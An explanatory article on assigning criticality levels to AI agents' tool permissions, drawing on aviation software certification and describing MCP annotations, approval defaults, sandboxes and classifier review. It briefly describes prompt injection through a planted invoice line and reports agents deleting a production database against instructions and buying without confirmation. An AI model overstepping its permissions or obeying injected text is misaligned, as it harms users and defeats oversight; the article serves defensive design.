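# Assigning Criticality Levels to the Tool Permissions of AI Agents

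## AI agents, tool permissions and the case for grading them

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal in repeated steps and acts by calling tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a search service, a payment system or a command line. The tools that make an agent useful also let it do damage. Assigning criticality levels to an agent's tool permissions means grading each permission by the worst outcome that could follow from its failure, and requiring more evidence of safety for higher grades. The idea comes from avionics certification, in which aviation authorities approve the electronic systems of aircraft.

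### From a model's request to a payment

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. For example, an agent given photos of travel receipts reads each one, extracts the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense. If the employer's expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, a fixed script would stop, but the agent can offer to look up the expense policy and then try again.

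A permission is the authority to call a given tool, with any limits on arguments, data and credentials that come with it. For example, a firm might give four permissions to a purchasing agent that handles supplier invoices: reading the supplier database, sending email, paying invoices of up to $5,000 each with no daily cap, and running shell commands. Shell commands are typed instructions to a computer's operating system, which an employee might use to convert a batch of files.

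Suppose a packaging supplier sends an invoice for $3,200. The model only produces output, mostly text, so it cannot pay the invoice itself. A second piece of software, the host, runs the model and forwards its tool calls to a third, the server, which provides the tools. The host can be a coding assistant, a chat application or a program that the firm writes for itself. Hosts and servers commonly exchange messages through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and has since donated to the Linux Foundation.

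Under *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol standard that covers tool calls, the host first requests a list of tools from the payment server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema. The schema formally defines the arguments the tool accepts, which here might be a supplier number, a bank account and an amount. The host gives the model these descriptions along with the invoice, and the model outputs a request that names the payment tool and fills in the arguments. No money has moved yet, and the host can still refuse the request, show it to an employee or pass it on. If the host passes it on, the server checks the arguments and instructs the bank, which is the first step that changes anything in the world. The server returns the outcome to the host, the host adds it to the model's input, and the loop continues, perhaps with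 an email to the supplier.

When a tool call fails, hosts should pass errors such as an out-of-range argument back to the model so that it can correct the argument and retry. This is useful for a mistyped date, but it also means that when a $7,000 payment is refused, the model receives information about where the limit lies.

Under the Model Context Protocol, the host keeps the full conversation and each server receives only the information it needs. The payment server can confirm that $3,200 is under the ceiling, but it has no access to the email from which the agent may have taken the account number. The host does have access to that email, and the protocol makes the host responsible for consent and security policy.

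What a permission allows therefore depends largely on the host's settings. In Anthropic's own applications, a user can mark each action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked. An agent might, for example, read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. Servers can restrict access further, because the Model Context Protocol lets them list only the tools that the caller's credentials cover. The protocol also recommends, but does not enforce, that a person always be able to deny a call.

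Practice falls well short of that recommendation. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code of servers and hosts. They counted a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. In a sample of 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry, an estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 82–95%). Of 25 popular open-source host applications, 16 had no approval step by default. When the researchers paired sampled destructive tools with these applications, 60.7% of the pairs ran without enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source products lowered the figure to 47.5%. If a firm grants a permission for a destructive tool and keeps the default settings, the call will therefore often run without human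 approval.

### Why people look to aviation

Avionics certification demands more effort where failure would do more harm, which is why it appeals to people outside aviation. Engineers list an aircraft's failure conditions, meaning harmful effects on the whole aircraft considered separately from their causes, and give each a severity class from no safety effect up to catastrophic, the class for multiple deaths. The class determines how much evidence the manufacturer must produce about how it developed the system, from level A, the strictest, to level E. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large airplanes, exhaustive testing of a complex, integrated system may be impossible or impractical because engineers cannot determine all its states or would need too many tests. Manufacturers can instead show that they looked for errors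 in a disciplined way, with the rigor required depending on what a malfunction could do. Flight controls therefore need far more evidence than a seat-back entertainment system, which needs little more than a demonstration that it cannot interfere with anything important.

Supporters also cite the safety record of software that met DO-178, the aviation industry's software standard. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, says that no recorded commercial crash was due to a failure in such software. That claim covers only software failures, and software that meets its requirements can still contribute to a crash if the requirements are wrong, as happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

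Researchers who study agents have arrived at a similar principle. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that standard tests report an average success rate, which counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as equal failures. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. When they scored 15 models, they kept harm out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would otherwise earn a good average.

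The same concern appears in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had not analyzed how critical the hazard was, so they could not compare the rigor of the argument with what was at stake. Their own estimate pointed to high criticality.

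There is some evidence that agents' dangerous actions are rare enough to make selective effort worthwhile. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. These are a model's estimates about one provider's traffic, nearly half of it software engineering, so they are a weak guide to how agents would behave in a purchasing department. Counting calls also doesn't measure what a permission allows, since an agent that has used its shell only to list files for a year may still be able to delete them.

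Treating every permission as dangerous also has drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts. Yao and colleagues calculated that if every host prompted for all tools except those whose servers mark them as read-only or non-destructive, the share of unapproved pairs would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among tools that had looked suspicious and turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user faces a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Sound grading would let a firm limit prompts and testing to the permissions that warrant them.

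### Severity, assurance and autonomy

Discussions of agent risk often conflate three quantities. One is severity, which is how bad a failure would be. Severity depends only on the failure condition, whatever its cause. If the firm pays $3,200 into the wrong account, the loss is the same whether the model misread a digit, the payment server had a bug or a fraudster forged the invoice.

Assurance is how much evidence the developer must produce. The FAA defines development assurance as the planned and systematic actions a developer takes to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

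Autonomy is how far the agent acts without its user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities and tools. Its example is an agent that can call only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision, and so has a great deal of autonomy but almost no power over the world. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to consult its user has much more power but little autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, makes the related point that being able to do a task does not mean being authorized to do it, just as a fully capable employee may still have to seek approval. Both papers propose five-level scales of autonomy, which are different from aviation's five levels of assurance.

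The purchasing agent shows how autonomy, severity and assurance can change separately. If the firm requires an employee to approve every payment, the agent's autonomy falls. A wrong payment of $5,000 would still cost $5,000, so its severity stays the same, but it becomes less likely if the employee reviews payments carefully. If the firm instead tests the agent for six months, it gains assurance, but the wrong payment would still cost the same. A daily cap, by contrast, would limit how much the firm can lose in a run of bad payments before somebody notices.

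Anthropic's data on actual use also show that autonomy and risk can differ. The study scored each on a scale of 1 to 10, defining risk by the harm that could follow if something went wrong. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Requests to move containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A firm that graded permissions by autonomy alone would put its effort into the health checks, even though they carry less risk.

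In aerospace, "criticality level" commonly refers to the severity category of the failure to which a software component could contribute, as in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). For an agent's permission, the criticality level instead corresponds to the assurance level. The severity of the possible failure determines this level, and the level determines how much evidence the firm needs before it grants the permission.

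### The argument in six premises

Under the proposal, a firm would identify the worst failure condition that each permission could produce, assign the permission a matching criticality level, and grant it only after obtaining the evidence required for that level. Six things must be true for this to work as it does in aviation.

1. An assessor can rank the worst harm that each permission allows. The FAA defines its severity classes by effects on the airplane, its occupants and its crew. A purchasing agent needs a ranking in other terms, such as money lost, data exposed or work destroyed.

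2. Developers can obtain evidence that matches each rank. At level A, aviation engineers trace every element of the code back to a requirement and every requirement forward to a test. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, concludes that this cannot carry over to AI systems as wholes, because the link between what developers require and what a trained model does is statistical. He would apply aviation's demands to the documents that govern an agent, such as its written instructions. The premise is that developers can find some body of evidence about the agent itself that does the same job.

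3. The safeguards that the firm relies on fail independently. These might be the model's training, a gate (a deterministic check outside the model that allows or refuses a tool call) and a human approver. Three safeguards are worth more than one only if a single error cannot defeat them all. The FAA is strict here, and counts any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as one failure.

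4. An assessor can judge permissions one at a time. Reading the supplier database has a worst case and so does sending email. A separate grade for each assumes that the two together allow nothing worse than the grades already cover. The US rule for large airplanes requires engineers to consider systems both separately and in relation to other systems.

5. Failures are errors, not choices by an adversary. The FAA's definition of an external event covers gusts, lightning and bird strikes and excludes sabotage, and Rabanser and colleagues also leave attacks out of their reliability scores. The main worry for agents is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. A line of text in an invoice, telling the agent to use a new bank account, would be enough to attempt it.

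6. The ranking stays true in use. Aviation has explicit rules for change. Zietsman describes those in DO-330, the standard for software that developers use in certification work: if they alter the software, they must requalify whatever the change affects, and if they alter only its surroundings, they must show that the new ones are equivalent. An agent's surroundings can change without any decision by the firm that approved it. An MCP server can add a tool to its list while the agent is in service, and a provider can replace the model. The premise is that the grade survives such changes, or that somebody revises it when it does not.

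## How avionics certification sets an assurance level for each function

To get a new airliner approved in the US, a manufacturer must satisfy section 25.1309, a federal rule that requires failures to be rarer the more harm they would do. FAA guidance describes one acceptable way to satisfy the rule and refers manufacturers to industry documents for the details. Two of these, published by the engineering society SAE International, are ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A, on safety assessment methods. The standards body RTCA publishes DO-178C, the current revision of the software standard. Manufacturers may propose other methods, but *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, states that those who choose DO-178C should meet every objective for the software's level.

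### From a function to a severity class

Engineers first define the system and list its functions, the things it does for the aircraft, such as slowing it on the runway. They then identify each function's failure conditions and classify them by severity in a functional hazard assessment. LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* notes that under ARP4754B this assessment comes before system development. Engineers can do it that early because a failure's severity doesn't depend on its cause. They update the assessment as the design develops.

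For each function, they consider what would happen if it stopped working, if it malfunctioned and the crew could tell, and if it malfunctioned and nobody noticed. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) points out that malfunction is often more serious than loss. A pilot may follow a plausible wrong reading, but would know to look at another instrument if the display were blank.

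Engineers can do this without analyzing the software. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Its software may be very complex, but its only potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and no prediction.

The next step is to judge how each failure condition would affect the aircraft, the people on board and the crew. The FAA defines five classes and gives each an allowed probability.

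| Severity class | Aircraft | Occupants and others, except flight crew | Flight crew | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect on safety or operation | Inconvenience | No extra work | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of capability or safety margin | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of capability or safety margin | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
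| Hazardous | Large loss of capability or safety margin | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Distress or workload so great that the crew may make mistakes or leave tasks unfinished | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Normally the loss of the aircraft | Two or more deaths | Deaths or incapacitation | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

These are averages for an aircraft type. To calculate one, engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the life of all aircraft of that type by the hours they expect those aircraft to fly. They don't have to do this for minor conditions, because the FAA accepts that ordinary industry practice already meets the limit.

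The class also depends on the circumstances. Engineers must account for anything that would make the failure worse, such as bad weather or a long diversion. They may also account for anything that would reduce its effects, such as a second system that does the same job or a crew that can recognize the problem and act in time. But the FAA limits how far they can rely on the crew. Crew action cannot replace sound design, and the agency doesn't consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error.

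The limit of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they wanted system failures to cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours. Analyzing every hazard together proved impractical. They instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

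Rushby derives the same figure another way. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and no more than about one should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each condition is allowed a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Recent aircraft types are produced in the thousands and fly more hours, so the original assumptions no longer hold, but the FAA has kept the number because safety in service remains acceptable. It treats the probabilities as aids to engineering judgment, and meeting them isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

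Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. If one broken valve could bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer can't satisfy the rule with data showing that such valves break once in ten billion hours. It must add a second valve or change the design. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree won't happen, but manufacturers can't use probabilities to justify it.

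### A worked example: fire in the cargo hold

In a cargo hold's fire protection system, detectors warn the crew of smoke or heat, and the crew can then release a suppressant into the hold.

If the fire protection system breaks down and alerts the crew, they know they have lost a safeguard and can land early if necessary. An assessor might class this as minor or major, depending on how far the aircraft is from an airport. If the system raises a false alarm, the crew will probably treat it as real, release the suppressant and divert. This significantly increases their workload, and passengers could be hurt in an evacuation, so it fits the definition of major. If a detector fails silently, nothing happens until there is a fire, which can then burn unchecked, so the combination of silent failure and fire is catastrophic.

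Suppose a fire starts in the hold once in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The fire protection system could be out of action up to 1% of the time and still keep unprotected fires to 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fairly unreliable system would meet that target, so the FAA sets a stricter minimum. If the system has no backup, any single failure that disables it should meet the criteria for a major failure condition, which means a probability of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour and a matching level of development assurance.

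A detector that fails silently could also stay broken for years if nobody checks it. The FAA expects manufacturers to reveal such failures through monitoring wherever practical. For those that remain, one acceptable limit on the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is 1 in 1,000. If the detector fails once in 100,000 flight hours, someone must check it at least every 100 flight hours, because 10⁻⁵ × 100 = 10⁻³. The probability that a fire starts while the detector is broken is then at most 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is within the limit for a catastrophic condition.

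This calculation covers worn sensors and broken wires, but not a mistake in the alarm software, which would be present in every aircraft of the type from its first flight. Engineers address such mistakes through the assurance level, which for this system would be at least C, the level for major failure conditions.

### What developers must do at each level

A function's worst failure condition determines its level. Engineers then allocate levels to the hardware and software that perform the function, sometimes assigning a lower level to parts that independently guard against each other's failures. For software, DO-178C sets a list of objectives for each level. *Beyond Tradition* (2023) and *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* agree on the number of objectives at each level from A to D. Rapita Systems, which sells testing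 tools, gives the same totals in its *DO-178C Guidance* and also lists how many objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than an item's producer must verify it.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Of which with independence | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Every decision |
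| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Some accounts give 66, 65, 57 and 28 objectives for levels A to D, which are the totals for the previous revision, DO-178B.

The number of objectives rises unevenly between levels. Level C has 36 more than level D, but level B adds only seven more and level A only two. *Explicate ’78*, a NASA project sponsored by the FAA, explains what changes at each step (Holloway and Graydon, 2018). At level D, developers show that the software's high-level requirements follow from the requirements for the whole system, and that the finished program meets them and copes with abnormal conditions. They don't have to produce evidence about the detailed design until level C, where they must write low-level requirements and check the source code against them. Level B adds decision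 coverage, much more independent checking, and six objectives on whether the design suits the computer it will run on and whether developers can verify it. Level A adds further independent checks and stricter test coverage, all meant to increase confidence in the evidence.

Traceability connects the layers. In the fire protection system, a requirement to warn the crew within a minute might link upward to the aircraft's need to survive a cargo fire, and downward to detailed requirements, code and tests. Code with no link upward may do something nobody asked for, and developers may have forgotten to implement or test a requirement with no link downward.

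Test coverage also checks the same links. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them and measure which parts of the code they exercise. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains that code the tests don't exercise points to a missing requirement or to behavior that nobody specified.

Suppose an alarm should sound if two smoke detectors both trigger or a heat sensor triggers. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make each decision come out both ways, so that the alarm sounds in one test and stays silent in another. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Four tests are enough for this, while testing every combination of the three sensors would take eight.

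| Smoke detector 1 | Smoke detector 2 | Heat sensor | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Off | Sounds |
| Off | On | Off | Silent |
| On | Off | Off | Silent |
| On | Off | On | Sounds |

The first two rows differ only in smoke detector 1, the first and third only in smoke detector 2, and the last two only in the heat sensor.

Now suppose a programmer writes "or" instead of "and," so that one smoke detector is enough to set off the alarm. Two tests, one with all three sensors on and one with all three off, achieve decision coverage, and the faulty program passes both. MC/DC requires a test with only one smoke detector on, which would expose the mistake.

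Developers also have to justify their trust in the tools that measure coverage. These tools need stricter qualification at levels A and B than at lower levels, according to *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024), a study of whether the programming language Rust could be used at level A.

### Why a level is not a failure rate

Level A is easily mistaken for a guarantee that software will fail no more than once in a billion hours, because catastrophic failure conditions have both that limit and that level. Rapita Systems lists the failure rates and levels side by side in its table. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) also pairs them, to compare image classifiers with safety-critical systems, but acknowledges that treating levels simply as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice. Lohn notes that DO-178C warns that engineers cannot quantify the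 likelihood of a software error as they can for random hardware failures.

A manufacturer can estimate how quickly smoke detectors wear out by running a thousand of them, but software doesn't wear out. A program that mistakenly uses "or" instead of "and" will raise a false alarm whenever just one smoke detector triggers, on every aircraft that carries it. How often that happens depends on how often a single detector triggers, which the developers may not have foreseen.

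Testing can't establish the software's failure rate at the strictest level. Even one billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take a single computer about 114,000 years, would be only modest evidence for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded in a 1993 paper that nobody can confirm such extreme dependability numerically. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, which cites their conclusion, finds that many of the models used to predict software failure rates rest on unwarranted assumptions and don't merit confidence.

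In other industries, a "safety integrity level" can refer both to a target failure rate for a safety function and to a set of development methods. In aviation, a software level describes only how thoroughly developers must look for mistakes. A firm that adopted the aviation scheme for its purchasing agent therefore couldn't infer from a level A grade that the agent would make a wrong payment only once in a billion hours.

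### Do stricter levels produce safer software?

Aviation software has an excellent safety record, but that record is for certification as a whole and doesn't show that level A software contains fewer faults than level B software, or level B fewer than level C. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, knew of no public data on the defect rate at level A, on differences between the five levels or on the value of any single objective. The companies that hold such data don't publish it.

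Daniels cites only one comparison between levels, Andy German's automated analysis of the code for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft, published in 2003, which found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B. This is weak evidence against grading in general, because DO-178B had only one more objective at level A than at level B, although it also required more independence, and anomalies in code are not the same as failures in flight. The finding also doesn't show whether level C improves on level D, where the current standard adds most of its objectives. But it does give some reason to doubt that moving from level B to level A removes many more coding faults.

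Daniels proposed an experiment that would test the levels directly. One team would verify an existing open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to level D. A second team would verify the same program to level C, then do the extra work for level B and finally for level A. Researchers could then compare the number of defects found with the effort spent at each step.

Without such data, it is hard to separate the effect of the standard from other causes of aviation's safety record. Rushby suggests that the record also reflects a small number of experienced companies with a strong safety culture, close supervision by firms such as Boeing and Airbus, careful accident investigation and slow technical change. Pilots also contribute. Daniels describes a Boeing 777 that briefly went out of control because the unit supplying its flight data failed; the pilot disengaged the autopilot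 and landed normally. A firm that borrowed the levels for AI agents would not automatically get any of these protections.

There is also a theoretical puzzle, which Rushby calls a conundrum. The limits on failure conditions are probabilities, but the objectives in DO-178C concern correctness, and developers simply meet more of them at higher levels. Why should more evidence of correctness make failures rarer? Rushby's answer, which builds on work by Littlewood, Strigini and Antonia Bertolino, is that each extra piece of evidence makes it more likely that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. In simplified form:

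P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(software fails, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect and require enough random testing to bring the chance that it fails below about 1 in 1,000. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail. The risk of failure then depends only on the chance that the software is imperfect, so a stricter level is worthwhile if it reduces that chance.

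This explains how grading could work, but Rushby doubts that level A reduces that chance to one in a billion. Given the incidents on record, recent aircraft software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. If the extensive testing of complete aircraft accounts for a factor of 1,000, software developed to level A may have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that much of the software's safety comes from testing that developers take no credit for under DO-178.

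*Explicate '78* reconstructed the argument implied by the text of DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon worked through the standard level by level and did not invent reasons where it gave none. They found very few reasons. For example, developers must show that high-level requirements are verifiable at level C and above, but neither the standard nor its supporting documents explain why they can skip this at level D. The committee behind DO-178C had tried to write a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they disagreed about why, and even more about why particular objectives belonged at particular levels. The boundaries between levels therefore rest on professional consensus, and anyone designing levels for AI agents will have to draw and defend new ones.

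The reconstruction also showed how much DO-178C depends on a separate safety process. Its objectives concern whether software meets its requirements, but regulators want to conclude that the software is safe. Holloway and Graydon consider this step justified in aviation because the safety process sets the requirements and the level, and reviews any new requirements that emerge during software development. They think some critics of the standard have missed this. However, a mistake in the safety process carries over into software development. Assigning level D to software whose failure could be catastrophic makes developers more likely to miss critical errors, while assigning level A to software whose failure would be minor wastes money.

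Other critics object to relying on process at all. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, observe that developers justify software as fit for use mainly by citing the standard they followed. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that makers of dependable systems do far more reviewing, documenting and testing than others but use the same underlying methods, which cannot dependably deliver today's complex applications. One alternative is to require a safety case for each system, in which developers must explain why their evidence is sufficient. Rushby sees advantages in this but notes that it can also fail badly. A review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless. Standards at least preserve what an industry has learned and set a minimum that every developer must reach.

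The most serious objection is that much of the extra work at higher levels, such as stricter test coverage, goes into removing programming errors, which developers already do well. Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software trace back to flawed requirements and none to programming errors. Daniels cites a catalog of incidents with a similar pattern, including a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw. In most of them, the software did what its requirements specified, but this was unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. The same evidence suggests that DO-178 is effective at removing programming errors.

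In aviation, developers check the requirements before software development begins, and the FAA expects them to show that the requirements are complete and correct. Rushby still sees a weak point where system requirements become software requirements, and suggests adding a simple monitor that checks whether the system meets its safety requirements during operation.

A firm setting up a purchasing agent may have no separate safety process to supply the agent's requirements. Holloway and Graydon warn that software developers who write their own requirements would not be well served by adopting DO-178C alone. Suppose the firm requires the agent to pay an invoice only if the supplier's name appears in the database. Thorough testing could show that the agent always follows this rule, but it could still pay $5,000 into a fraudster's account because nobody required it to check the account number.

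## How agent developers grade tools now

A firm that sets up a purchasing agent today will find that other people have already graded some of its tools. The author of the payment server may have labeled the payment tool, the host may have its own approval rules, and the firm's cloud provider may recommend a risk rating. Nearly all of these grades determine when the software should stop and ask a person. Unlike assurance levels in aviation, they rarely determine how much evidence the firm needs before it gives the agent the tool.

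### Labels from the tool's author

Since March 2025, Model Context Protocol servers have been able to attach four true-or-false hints, called annotations, to each tool they list. A post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains what each hint means, what a host should assume if it is missing, and how the host might use it.

| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing | Possible use by a host |
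|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No | If yes, skip the confirmation prompt |
| Destructive | Can it delete or overwrite things, as well as add them? | Yes | If yes, warn the user first |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | If yes, retry after a failure |
| Open-world | Does it interact with outside parties or systems? | Yes | If yes, check the output for untrusted content |

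An unlabeled tool gets the worst-case value for every hint. Hosts must also treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a tool's author could label it read-only even if it deletes files. When the designers first discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a host could use a label it couldn't trust. They decided to let each host choose how much weight to give the hints.

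The payment tool shows how little the hints can express. It isn't read-only, and it isn't idempotent unless the server rejects duplicates, because a repeated call would pay the supplier twice. It's less clear whether the tool is destructive. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and a payment adds a transaction without overwriting anything, so an honest author might label it non-destructive. But Yao and colleagues count any tool that moves money as destructive. The hints also can't include an amount, so a tool that can pay $5 gets the same labels as one that can pay $5,000.

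Tool authors also don't know where their tools will be used. A tool that reads a supplier database would be labeled "read-only" whether a firm stores a public catalog or bank details there. Aviation engineers avoid this problem by classifying a failure according to its effect on the particular aircraft.

In practice, most tool developers add no annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers on GitHub and found that only 325 (18%) had any. The tools' written descriptions did little to make up for this, since 65% stated only the tool's basic function and 7% mentioned security restrictions or possible misuse.

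Some large users of the protocol want more labels. By March 2026, five proposals were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for marking sensitive data and untrusted content. The maintainers suggest judging each proposal first by what a host would do differently with the new label. They designed the hints to guide hosts while an agent is running, and advise hosts to rely on deterministic controls, such as network restrictions, for anything that must be guaranteed.

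### Risk ratings in developers' guidance

Developers who follow OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* rate each tool themselves as low, medium or high risk. They consider whether the tool can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Before using a high-risk tool, the agent can pause for an automated check or pass the decision to a person. The guide lists payments among the actions that call for human oversight. It gives no formula for combining the factors, so two developers could rate an email tool differently, since an email costs nothing to send but is hard to take back.

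Amazon's cloud business, AWS, grades an agent's actions in three tiers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifies an operator of medium-risk ones, and waits for approval of anything high-risk or irreversible. AWS suggests writing the tiers as rules in a gateway outside the model, so that enforcing them doesn't depend on the agent.

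AWS's security guidance is stricter than this reliability guidance. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets the agent read freely but requires one reviewer's approval for even a low-risk change. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which might mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. The purchasing agent could correct a supplier's phone number without approval under the reliability guidance, but would have to wait for a reviewer under the security guidance.

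AWS's security guidance also recommends assigning the ratings by fixed rules, with the option of adding a model's opinion. A language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent shouldn't have the final say, because a forged invoice could cause it to rate a payment as low-risk. The guidance allows reviewers to give standing approval for routine operations, but only within narrow limits. An employee might approve all payments to one supplier's registered account, but not every payment the agent makes.

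Governments have given similar advice. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. TechInformed reports that the agencies recommend human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also recommend that a person review any request to delete logs before it goes through, which would make it harder for an agent to erase the record of a mistake. According to MeriTalk, they advise organizations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive uses and learn how the system behaves before moving to more critical ones.

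### How coding agents grade commands

A shell can list files or erase them, so a single rating doesn't suit it. The main coding agents therefore limit what the shell can reach and set rules for individual commands.

OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex can normally edit files and run commands in its working folder, but has no network access and must ask for approval to exceed these limits. It also asks before calling any tool labeled destructive by its author, even if the tool is also labeled read-only.

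Users can have a second agent review these requests. It may let low- and medium-risk actions proceed, but it requires sufficient authorization from the user for high-risk actions and refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

In current versions of Claude Code, Anthropic has made review by a second model the default for interactive sessions. The agent can read files and make most edits in its working folder without review, while most other actions go to the second model, a classifier. By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion from cloud storage, software releases to live systems and "force pushes," which can overwrite a project's shared history. It allows ordinary pushes to the project the agent is working on. A user can lift many of the blocks but has to name the particular danger, so "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify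 the branch the agent would overwrite. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic partly addresses AWS's concern about models that judge risk. When Claude Code sends an action to the classifier, it leaves out the results of earlier tool calls, so hostile text in a file can't reach the classifier directly. The text can still influence the agent's commands, which the classifier does see. Anthropic warns that this mode reduces prompts but doesn't guarantee safety.

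The sandbox is the closest of these controls to aviation's approach to severity. If the purchasing agent's shell can't reach the network or any files outside one folder, the worst outcome of a bad command is less severe, whatever the agent decides. Reviewing commands only makes the worst outcome less likely, and it depends on the reviewer recognizing a dangerous command.

### Tiers for whole agents

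Some institutions give one grade to the entire agent. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* places AI systems in low, moderate and high tiers according to their data, their tools and how independently they act. A system that can take hard-to-reverse actions belongs in the high tier. The purchasing agent would rank high because it can make payments, and that grade would also cover its access to the supplier database. Owners must test a moderate-risk system's accuracy and arrange for people to take over difficult cases. High-risk systems also need human oversight, an annual review and a tested way to shut them down.

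Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) propose a more detailed method in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the reversibility of its actions and how far harm could spread. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier. This resembles the aviation rule that a function's worst failure condition determines its level. Low-risk agents need documentation and logs, medium-risk agents need measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring, and high-risk agents need measures such as third-party validation.

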